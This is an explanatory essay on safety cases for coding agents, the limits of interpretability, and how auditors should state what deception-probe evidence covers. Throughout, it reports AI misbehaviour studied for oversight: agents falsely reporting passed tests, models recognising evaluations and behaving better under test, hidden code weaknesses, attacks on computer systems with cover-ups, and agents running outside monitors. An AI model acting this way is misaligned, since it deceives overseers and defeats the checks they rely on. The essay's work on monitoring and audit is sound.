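| The monitor covers at least 99% of attempts | A comparison of its records with separate records of computer and network use | Some agents may run outside both sets of records |
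| The probe raises an alarm on at least 95% of these | 59 independent, labelled runs without a miss, on the current model and threshold | The model may behave differently when it suspects a test |
| The reviewer confirms at least 95% of the real alarms | 59 staged cases mixed into the normal queue, all confirmed | Staged cases may be easier to recognise than real ones |
| Someone cancels the deletion within the hour in at least 95% of confirmed cases | 59 unannounced drills, some at night and at weekends, all in time | Two alerts may arrive at once |
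| Cancelling works at least 95% of the time | 59 trial cancellations on a copy of the system, all successful | The agent may be able to bypass the delay |

Multiplying the figures for the last five sub-claims gives 0.99 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81, so about 19% of attempts would succeed. With at most 5 attempts per million sessions, that is at most about 0.97 deletions, just inside the limit. If the company had evidence only for the one row that concerns the probe, it would know that the probe usually reacts to destructive actions but would know almost nothing about how often production data is deleted.

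A comparison of records can show that the monitor covers 99% of sessions, but the sub-claim is that it covers 99% of attempts. If the agent made all five attempts in sessions without a monitor, the monitor would cover none of them and all five would succeed. To rule this out, the company needs evidence that the agent behaves the same with and without the monitor, or a technical reason why the agent can't start without the monitor.

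Even if the company has 95% confidence in each of the six sub-claims, the chance that at least one bound is wrong could also be as high as 30%. For 95% confidence in all six together, it can aim for about 99.2% in each. The clean test of the probe then needs 94 cases instead of 59, and the same increase applies to the reviewer tests, the drills and the trial cancellations. At two drills a week, the company would need most of a year to finish 94, and the model would probably have changed by then.

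The argument would be simpler for this harm if a gateway blocked every deletion that a named person hadn't approved. One claim about the gateway would then replace the four rows from the probe to the cancellation, and the probe could remain as a backup in case the gateway has a fault. The longer argument is worth making mainly for harms that no gateway can detect, such as a deliberate weakness hidden in otherwise useful code. The first row is much harder to support for those harms, because such attempts don't show up in a command log.

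## Would a complete model of the internals settle the question?

A complete model of the internals would offer another way to find out how often a coding agent hides weaknesses in the code it writes. If people could work out from the network itself that the agent would never do this, they wouldn't need a monitor for it.

The hope that a complete model would settle the question motivates *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei argues that developers struggle to rule out harmful behaviour because they don't understand the mechanisms that would produce it. For example, they can only find out whether a trick gets a model to answer forbidden questions by trying it. If they could see the whole mechanism, they might be able to block all such tricks systematically.

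A fault that nobody has thought to look for must still be somewhere in the network's computation, so an account of the whole computation would include it. Nanda pointed out that an account of 99% of the computation might leave the fault out.

Amodei aimed for less than a complete model. He wanted a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, and he expected one within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Such a scan would be a very good partial monitor, but the value of finding nothing would still depend on the scan's recall.

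### A description short enough to use

In one sense, anyone who has a network's weights already has a complete account of it, because they can predict its output on any input by running it. But running the network shows nothing about the inputs they haven't tried, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different 20-token prompts. A useful account has to cover all the cases while being much shorter than a list of them.

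Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network into steps that people can follow. The team trained tiny networks to name the largest number in a short sequence. In the main version, each sequence has four numbers between 0 and 63, and the network has one layer with a single attention head. The head gives each number in the sequence a weight and copies information from the numbers in proportion to those weights.

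A proof of the network's accuracy has two parts. First, people prove that a certain calculation C, applied to the weights θ of any network of this design, never gives a result above that network's true accuracy:

C(θ) ≤ accuracy(θ) for every θ.

A computer then runs the calculation on one trained network, and the result is a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The length of the proof is the amount of computation this takes. The bound is tight if this minimum is close to the network's true accuracy.

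The simplest method is to run the network on all 64^4 = 16,777,216 sequences and count the correct answers. This gives an exact bound and requires no understanding of the network. With sequences of 20 numbers, there would be about 10^36 cases, far too many to run.

A shorter proof uses the network's mechanism. The head gives larger numbers more weight, and the information it copies from a number raises that number's score as the answer. Because the head's output is a weighted average, the numbers other than the largest and the last do the most harm when they are all the same. The last number needs separate treatment because the head computes its weights from that position. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. There are roughly 64³ = 262,144 ways to choose the three, and each needs a few checks. Any sequence that the proof can't certify counts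 as an error, which keeps the bound at or below the true accuracy.

A still shorter proof replaces parts of the network with simple rules, such as "the larger the number, the higher its attention score". The real network doesn't follow these rules exactly, so the proof also has to allow for the worst effect each deviation could have. Suppose the correct answer leads the runner-up by 1 point, and four deviations can each shift that lead by up to 0.3. If the deviations are independent, they will usually cancel in part, and the network will answer correctly. But in the worst case they reduce the lead by 1.2, so the proof can't certify the answer.

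Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism and generally gave weaker bounds. For proofs of similar length, a more accurate account of the mechanism gave a tighter bound. This makes proof length a good test of an explanation, because one that sounds right but leaves out much of the computation will give a poor bound. Gross and colleagues identified the build-up of unexplained remainders with no recognisable structure as a main obstacle to larger proofs.

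Later work took on harder tasks but still used small networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer that learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Their explanation of the networks led to a proof that ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Earlier explanations of such networks had given no useful bound on accuracy.

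That is real progress on explanation, but a threefold saving is far less than a language model would require. Anthropic had found over 30 million features, or recognisable concepts, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would put the share found at 3% or less. He also expected millions of circuits, chains of features that carry out a step of reasoning. In one known circuit, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". Researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand.

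### What a proof about harm would need

The toy proofs have another advantage, which is that "the largest number" is an exact standard. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, ask what a proof would need if the claim were about harm in the world. They propose three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
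- **A safety specification** states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes. The proof may concern a probability, such as less than one violation in a million sessions.

A complete account of the network's internals would help with only the third part. Suppose engineers could prove that the coding agent deletes data only in databases marked as test copies. If the company mistakenly marks a production database as a test copy in one session in 100,000, and the agent deletes something in 30% of those sessions, it will delete production data three times in a million sessions. That is three times the limit in the safety claim. It happens without any fault in the network or the proof, because the world model wrongly assumed that the markings were right.

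The specification can also be wrong. If it prohibits "deleting production data without permission", somebody has to define permission. When a manager asks the agent to "clean up the old records", one reading allows the agent to delete them and another forbids it. Perfectly predicting the agent's next command doesn't settle which reading the company meant. A specification for hidden weaknesses in code would have to distinguish deliberate weaknesses from ordinary bugs, which requires defining intent in terms of the network's computation. Outcomes also depend on how people respond to the agent. If it always asks before it deletes anything, the number of bad deletions depends on how carefully engineers read its requests.

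Amodei acknowledges that even if researchers knew every concept and circuit in a model, there would still be "a gap from abstract theory to practical value". They would have to search millions of circuits, and a fault may consist of parts that look harmless separately. For example, one circuit might recognise which company a file belongs to, and another might choose the shorter of two ways to write a function. Only the connection between them would be suspicious, and researchers would have to know what to ask about it.

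A complete model isn't always necessary, either. The verifier in Dalrymple and colleagues' programme can check what an AI system produces, such as a program or a plan, without analysing the network that produced it. The gateway that blocks large payments is a simple case. People have also relied on machines they couldn't explain. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay on interpretability, notes that steam engines worked for a long time before thermodynamics made it possible to understand them. But a record of safe operation is harder to interpret for a language model than for a steam engine, because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

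### Two teams change their priorities

By the end of 2026, two of the best-known interpretability teams had stopped treating full reverse engineering as their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced that the Google DeepMind team had dropped that goal to work on problems it could help solve directly. They thought near-complete reverse engineering was still far out of reach, but they couldn't rule out that it would work with more time and investment, and they didn't ask others to stop pursuing it.

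One reason was their experience with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a very large list. The team spent much of 2024 on this method, hoping it would make any activation readable. They judged progress by how accurately the features reproduced the original activations and how few features that took. These scores improved, but Nanda and colleagues found it hard to say what the improvement meant. Zero error would be wonderful but is probably unrealistic, and nobody knew how much more people could safely conclude when the error shrank.

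They learned more when they tested the method on practical tasks. A probe built on a few readable features generally did not carry over to new kinds of input better than an ordinary probe, though they had predicted it would. Using the features to make a model unlearn something also worked poorly. They now ask researchers to choose a "proxy task", an objective test on which success would be real evidence of progress towards the final goal.

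Their main example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising the tests. When the auditors found a direction in the activations that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The true figure is uncertain, because the subtraction only partly removed the effect and may have changed other things. But the auditors were able to show that the 0% wasn't reliable without a complete model of the internals. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda used the same case to argue that a simple method can work better than complex ones.

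On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had mainly worked on decomposing models into understandable components and describing how these interact. The team now gives more weight to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

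Lindsey argues mostly from events. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes methods that read activations more urgent. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was computing when it did these things and what in its context led it to act. These questions are about particular incidents, and investigators can often make progress on them with partial tools.

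The announcement came less than a month before 2027, Amodei's target year. It is compatible with his target, since a tool can detect most problems without explaining the whole network. But if the team works mainly on such tools, its results will support claims about detection, and developers shouldn't present them as steps towards a proof that a model has no hidden faults.

### The case for continuing

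Some critics think that the pragmatic approach makes understanding less likely. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers who look inside a model take on extra burdens, yet must compete with methods that don't. Work then survives if it scores well, whether or not it explains anything. The post's example is the natural language autoencoder, which it says fails by both standards. Researchers can't trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented. The post concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the score.

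This complaint about incentives has some merit. But DeepMind's year with sparse autoencoders also shows that researchers who aim at understanding need a score, and can spend a long time improving the wrong one. Proof length may be a better score because it rewards explanation directly, although so far it works only on small networks.

One critic raised a broader objection in the comments on the DeepMind post, arguing that nobody can plan major scientific discoveries by their expected uses, and asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only ideas that would prove useful within ten years. The critic was mainly objecting to other safety research, which seemed to them to have stopped aiming at a solution. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Who is right depends largely on whether risks from AI can be reduced bit by bit, or whether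 some will remain until somebody understands how these systems think, and neither commenter has much evidence on that yet.

The strongest new evidence for the ambitious side appeared in late 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, challenges the belief that led researchers to sparse autoencoders. Early work on image models had found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, including one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. If networks work this way, researchers have to untangle the concepts before they can study anything else.

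Cammarata argues that the early evidence was misleading. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an image model in which almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He blames flaws in the network's design and weak tools for studying it. He reports that with later design improvements, and no change in model size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, a language model. When each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately, about 90% of them have one main job, often with small related offshoots.

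If this holds up, researchers could study a network's own neurons without worrying about what a sparse autoencoder leaves out. That would make a complete account more attainable than it looked in 2025. But Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis, and thezvi considers it an important result that some early reactions greatly exaggerated. thezvi also warns against reading the 90% as a jump from an earlier figure of 1.7%, because the two figures measure different things.

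Completeness is a much stricter standard than 90%. A model of this size has more than a million neurons, so even a few per cent without a clear explanation would be tens of thousands. Knowing what each neuron does also isn't the same as knowing what they do together, just as an auditor can't tell from a list of every employee's job whether two of them are committing fraud together.

A second Goodfire result raises the same doubt about rare behaviour. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that when Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that few neurons matter for a typical token. But suppose some of the removed activations are essential on one token in a million, and removing them raises the loss on that token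 from 2 to 12. The average loss would rise by only 0.00001, or 0.0005%. Removing the weak activations could therefore remove a mechanism that matters only in very rare situations while barely changing the average loss.

testingthewaters also recalls why researchers began to reverse-engineer language models. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues hoped to anticipate problems, perhaps even in powerful models that nobody had built yet. An explanation that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text is good evidence about ordinary text. To anticipate a problem, it also has to hold on inputs unlike any in the tests.

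### Excluding other routes

Partial understanding can support a strong claim if the claim is narrow enough. In his 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda suggested that tools that detect 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help, as long as other methods fill the gaps. That is a reasonable aim for monitoring in general, though researchers can sometimes do better for a single mechanism.

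Suppose a coding agent inserts a certain weakness in 30% of tasks that involve passwords. Researchers find a mechanism that seems responsible and switch it off. If the weakness then appears in none of 299 independent password tasks, they can be 95% confident that other mechanisms produce it in fewer than 1% of such tasks. They couldn't have learned this from a probe's score alone. They can also check the same mechanism in the next version of the model, but they would have to repeat the test for other mechanisms.

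The test for other routes is essential because networks can have spare ones. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found attention heads that copy the name "Mary" to the end. When they disabled these heads, the model did the task almost as well because other heads took over the copying. These backup heads had done much less of it while the main heads were working, so an account of only the active mechanism would have missed most of their importance. A spare route might also become active only on inputs that the 299 tasks don't include.

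Sometimes a developer can exclude every route at once by controlling what information reaches the model. The Bird Labs model promotes a fictional company only if the system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer. Suppose the operator's software removes the customer type from everything the model receives. The model's output depends only on its context, its weights and chance, so the operator can conclude, without finding the mechanism, that two customers who send the same words will get answers with the same probabilities. This conclusion fails if the context still contains a clue to the customer type, such as a company signature at the end of the customer's message.

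## How should an auditor state what a monitor's evidence covers?

Suppose a company tells an auditor, "Our deception probe is 96% accurate, so the model is honest." The probe monitors a coding agent, and the 96% comes from a test on 1,000 runs. In 100 of those runs, the agent reported that its code had passed its tests just after seeing them fail. The company had instructed the agent to lie in 60 of these 100 runs, and in the other 40 the agent gave the false report without being told to.

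| Kind of run | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False report, with an instruction to lie | 60 | 56 |
| False report, without an instruction | 40 | 22 |
| True report | 900 | 18 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a monitor classifies correctly, which here is (56 + 22 + 882) / 1,000 = 96%. Most of those correct classifications are of the 900 truthful runs, and a monitor that never raised an alarm would have scored 90%. The probe detected only 55% of the lies that nobody asked for, which are the ones that matter in real use.

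Even 100% recall wouldn't show that the model is honest, because the company chose how many false reports to put in the test. The result shows how the probe responds to false reports, but not how often the agent makes them.

The company could catch this lie without a probe by comparing the agent's report with the test log. It used such lies because the log makes the labels reliable, and it hopes the probe will also catch lies that leave no record. An auditor can confirm the probe's test result, but has to make clear that the result does not cover unrecorded lies.

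### Eight fields that define the result

Gao's audit found that monitors with good AUROCs could fail at fixed thresholds. Gao proposes a "contract" with eight fields for any claim about an activation monitor. The last column shows the entries for the invented probe.

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the monitor should detect or predict | The agent reports passing tests that it has seen fail |
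| Observability | What a monitor without activations could see at that moment | The agent's messages and commands, but not the test output |
| Identity | What must not appear in both the training and test data | The programming task |
| Timing | When the monitor computes its score | After the agent writes its report, before anyone reads it |
| Unit | What counts as one case | One run, from the assignment to the report |
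| Comparator | The rival monitor, with its data and compute | A language model that reads the messages and commands |
| Calibration | The data and rule behind the threshold | 400 other truthful runs, with a 3% limit on false alarms |
| Cost | What the monitor and its alarms cost | About 20 needless reviews per 1,000 truthful runs; review time unmeasured |

Gao describes the contract as more than a reporting checklist, because a different entry in any field can define a different quantity. For example, the unit in the AgentDojo experiment was a case made up of ten attempts at the same task. When Gao recalculated the results with one attempt per case, the text monitor's recall at the 5% false-alarm budget was 36% (5 of 14 bad cases) instead of 5% (2 of 38). The samples are small, but neither figure is a mistake. The 36% describes a system that tries a task once and the 5% describes a system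 that may try it ten times, so a reader needs to know the unit to tell which figure applies.

The observability field matters in the invented case because the agent saw the test output and the text monitor didn't. If the probe outperforms the text monitor, part of the difference may come from that output. The company had a reason to withhold the output from the text monitor, since no such record would exist for the lies it cares about, but the auditor still has to mention that it was withheld.

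### Three levels of claim

Once the contract is filled in, Gao sorts results into three levels. The lowest, "representation accessibility", means that a probe the researcher fixed in advance can rank new bad cases above harmless ones.

For "restricted predictive value", the probe must also improve on a capable monitor that uses the stated observable information at the same moment, and the improvement must be larger than chance would explain. For "alarm-policy validity", the most demanding level, the threshold must come from independent data, false alarms in the test must stay within the budget, and recall must reach a minimum set in advance. The researcher must have planned for enough bad cases, and the test must include them.

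A result gets the highest level it can reach without failing an earlier one, and a researcher can't raise it by redefining the target after the experiment. In the invented test, the probe's signal is readable. At the same false-alarm rate, the text monitor caught 12 of the 40 unprompted lies and the probe caught 22. The probe caught 12 that the text monitor missed, and missed 2 that the text monitor caught. The gain is 10 cases, or 25 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 42 points. The result therefore reaches restricted predictive value, but no higher, because the company had set a minimum recall of 80% and the probe's recall was 55%.

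None of Gao's four settings supported a valid alarm policy. The monitors for high-stakes messages and refusals reached restricted predictive value. The monitors for the two agent settings stayed at the lowest level because adding activations didn't reliably improve on the text monitor.

This strict order has a drawback for a safety audit. Suppose a probe catches 95% of lies within its false-alarm limit, and a text monitor does equally well. Under Gao's rule, the claim stays at the lowest level because the probe adds nothing to the text monitor. That makes sense for judging what activations contribute, but a company that runs only the probe would still have a good alarm. An auditor should therefore report the alarm policy's performance separately from the comparison with the text monitor.

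A valid alarm policy also doesn't show that acting on the alarms helps. Gao treats that as a separate question and cites work in which a monitor predicted agents' failures with an AUROC of 0.94, but intervening on its warnings could make the agents less successful.

### What the contract leaves out

Gao designed the contract for one fixed evaluation and says that it is neither a safety case nor an authorisation to deploy. An auditor has to add several facts to it for a monitor in live use.

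An auditor should state which model version was tested. Gao's AgentDojo entry names the frozen model, but the definition of the identity field doesn't require this. The auditor of the invented probe records that the test used version 4.2 of the agent, that the company still runs that version, and that the monitor covers 80% of the agent's runs. If unprompted false reports are as common in the other runs, the probe flags about 0.80 × 0.55 = 44% of them overall.

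The auditor cannot list every untested fault, but can compare the test with the company's own risk assessment and name every fault that appears only in the assessment. Here the test omits lies that leave no record, lies about anything except test results, and runs in which several agents work together.

Readers also need to know who wrote the test cases. In the example, the team that trained the probe also wrote them. People who know a probe's training data can easily write test cases that resemble it without meaning to. An auditor can check for this by writing a few dozen new cases, and should report both results if recall on the new ones is much lower.

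Training a model against a probe can stop the probe's score from tracking the behaviour, so it matters whether the company used this probe in training. The company states that it didn't, but the auditor has seen no training records, so the report has to attribute that claim to the company.

The report should also state how quickly reviewers respond to alarms. The company's reviewers look at each alarm within one working day, but the agent's code can enter the product within an hour, so an alarm usually won't keep faulty code out.

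Finally, the finding needs a rule for when it expires. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that auditors list the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version and safety configuration, and that the finding lapse automatically when an important condition changes. They acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on how large a change should trigger a new review, so for now each auditor has to choose the triggers and state them.

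### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants have long had to sign conclusions about things they could examine only in part. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets rules for this work. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) distinguishes two levels of assurance for matters other than past financial accounts.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a direct opinion, such as "the company counted the alarms correctly". For limited assurance, the auditor does fewer checks, accepts a higher risk, and states the conclusion in negative form, such as "based on the checks we made, nothing has come to our attention that makes us believe the count is materially wrong". The checks must still be extensive enough to raise readers' confidence by a clearly worthwhile amount.

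As with a silent monitor, the value of a negative conclusion depends on how likely the checks were to find an error. Readers can't judge this unless the auditor lists the checks next to the conclusion.

One report can combine reasonable and limited assurance. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) includes a model report on a company's sustainability statement that does this, and the probe's auditor could do the same. After rerunning the probe and comparing every label with the test logs, the auditor could give reasonable assurance that the probe flagged 22 of the 40 runs. The claim that the company never used the probe in training would need separate wording, because the only evidence for it is the company's word.

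A scope limitation arises when the auditor can't obtain the evidence needed for a conclusion. If it affects one part of the subject, the auditor can sign a qualified conclusion, which accepts the rest and names the exception. For example, the company might have lost the logs for six truthful runs, so nobody can check their labels. If a qualified conclusion isn't enough, ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to disclaim a conclusion, which means stating that they can't give one, or to withdraw where the law allows. This would apply if the company refused to show any logs, because the auditor couldn't check any labels and so shouldn't sign any figure for recall.

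ISAE 3000 also distinguishes engagements in which the auditor does the measuring from those in which the company does the measuring and the auditor checks it. AI developers could easily adopt this distinction. "An outside auditor tested our monitor" is a different claim from "an outside auditor checked our test of our monitor", and it is better publicity.

### How access limits the conclusion

How much an auditor can conclude depends on what the company lets them see. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites one auditing game in which success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

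Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which link the strength of a conclusion to the time and access behind it.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Inputs and outputs of several model versions, including written reasoning; some internal documents | Deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and actual practice |
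| 2, moderate | Months or longer | Some access to internals; samples of training and test logs; interviews across the company | Problems in parts that nobody sampled, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring, or collusion among several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections as well | Evasion methods that even well-funded designers don't know about |

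The levels describe confidence in the conclusion, not the safety of the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all developers of the most capable systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They roughly estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit costs $1 million or more. In January 2026, they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

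A level 1 auditor normally can't record activations, so they can't rerun a probe. They can send the company new conversations and ask for the scores, but they have to trust that the scores come from the right probe and model. At level 2, the auditor can repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the tested model matches the one in use. They might also find evidence in samples of the training logs that the company used the probe in training, but finding none wouldn't rule it out. Coverage is harder to verify, because a team whose agents run outside the monitoring system may also be missing from the records the company provides. To rule this out, the auditor needs something close to level 3, where they can examine any system and account for the company's use of computing power.

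One audit can reach different levels for different lines of the same statement. The auditor should either give the level for each line or state on the report's cover the level of the weakest evidence the conclusion depends on.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason. If the company in the example refused, without a good reason, to open records that would show whether it trained against the probe, the auditor should treat the refusal as evidence that it may have done so, rather than just leave a gap in the report.

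### What official guidance and the law ask for

An auditor reaches an assurance conclusion by comparing what is being assessed with benchmarks called criteria. Hardly any criteria exist for monitors of AI systems. Rao and colleagues' report, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, describes best practices and validated methods for monitoring AI systems after release as "nascent". The report draws on 87 papers and on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

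Several of the gaps that Rao and colleagues list affect probes directly. Reliable labels for live data are often late, expensive or missing. Practitioners lack agreed baselines and thresholds for action, and have trouble detecting when performance drifts. For security monitoring, Rao and colleagues single out the difficulty of detecting deceptive behaviour, since a system may act differently when it recognises a monitor. One workshop participant said that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how".

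The report collects the views of practitioners and researchers and doesn't test any methods, so it can't establish that no validated methods exist, which is how Gauci (2026) reads it in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*. That claim is also stronger than "nascent". There are sound ways to certify a threshold, for example, but auditors have no shared standard to cite. They can't simply write that a monitor "meets accepted practice", so they have to describe the method, state the pass mark and say who chose it. NIST (2026) lists the relationship between monitoring and auditing among its open questions.

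The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires yearly independent audits of large developers of frontier models. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later, and neither California nor New York requires them. DLA Piper (2026) calls it the only AI law in the United States that requires outside audits, though members of Congress have released a draft bill on the subject.

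The auditor must receive all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may restrict copying and note-taking, or require the auditor to work on its premises. The audit report must state whether the company has substantially complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, explain any material deviations and assess internal controls. It must also name the people involved, disclose conflicts of interest, and describe the methodology and the kind of information reviewed. The lead auditor must sign the report.

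The description of methods and information is the closest thing to a scope statement. The Act doesn't require auditors to list untested faults, give error rates or say when a finding expires. Auditors mainly assess whether a company complied with its published framework, so a company could pass with a weak probe if the framework didn't require a strong one. A yearly audit may also describe a model that the company has since replaced several times.

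A separate rule bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The rule could apply to the claim "The probe is 96% accurate, so the model is honest" if the company used it to argue that a catastrophic risk was low.

The company must publish a summary and a copy of the audit report within 30 days, but it may redact parts to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version. If an auditor puts the limits of a finding in the same paragraph as confidential technical details, the company may redact both, so the auditor should state the limits separately, without confidential information.

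### A statement short enough to read

A list of exclusions can run to many pages, and few people will read past the 96% in the summary to find the limits in an appendix. A short form, with the same lines in the same order for every monitor, puts the number and its limits in one place. Brundage and colleagues likewise recommend a standard public summary of scope, assurance level and conclusions.

The finding needs bounds as well as counts. The probe missed 18 of the 40 unprompted lies. As with a clean test, the upper bound on the miss rate m is the value at which so good a result would have only a 5% chance:

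P(at most 18 misses in 40 cases) = Σ C(40, k) mᵏ (1 − m)^(40−k) = 0.05, summed from k = 0 to 18,

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from 40. The solution is m ≈ 0.59, so recall is at least 41% at 95% confidence. The same method puts the false-alarm rate at no more than 3%. Both bounds assume independent runs like those in the test. For the invented probe, the auditor could then sign this:

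| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Without an instruction to lie, the agent falsely reported passing tests in 40 runs, and the probe flagged 22 of them. Recall on such runs is at least 41%. The probe also flagged 18 of 900 truthful runs; the false-alarm rate is at most 3%. Each bound has 95% confidence. |
| System | Version 4.2 of the coding agent, at the threshold the company fixed before the test |
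| Coverage | 80% of the agent's runs, according to company records |
| Evidence | The company's probe team wrote the tasks. We reran the probe and checked every label against the test logs. |
| Not tested | Lies that leave no record, lies about other subjects, groups of agents, and whether a response to an alarm prevents harm |
| Not verified | The company's statement that it has not used the probe in training |
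| Expires | After six months, or on new weights, a new threshold, a new kind of work or any use of the probe in training |
| Conclusion | The probe detects some false reports of test results. It caught more than a text monitor that could not see the test output, but fell short of the company's 80% target. We give no conclusion on whether the model is honest. |

The form leaves out the 60 instructed lies, which belong in the full report. Adding them to the finding would raise recall to 78%, mostly by including cases that the company doesn't expect in real use.

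A standard form can also become a formality. Brundage and colleagues warn of audits that turn into a "checkbox exercise", and a company could learn to design tests that make every line of the form look good. Two rules would make this harder. First, the auditor, not the company, would write the line on untested faults and could never leave it blank. Second, the company would have to agree in writing to the target, the unit and the pass mark before anyone sees the results, as researchers do when they register a study in advance.

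The company may still advertise that "independent auditors confirmed our deception probe". Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company publish its own summary with the auditor's confirmation that it is fair. An auditor could refuse to confirm any summary that gives the finding but omits the lines on coverage and untested faults. The finding expires when the company releases version 4.3, and the published form should be marked "expired" until somebody repeats the test.
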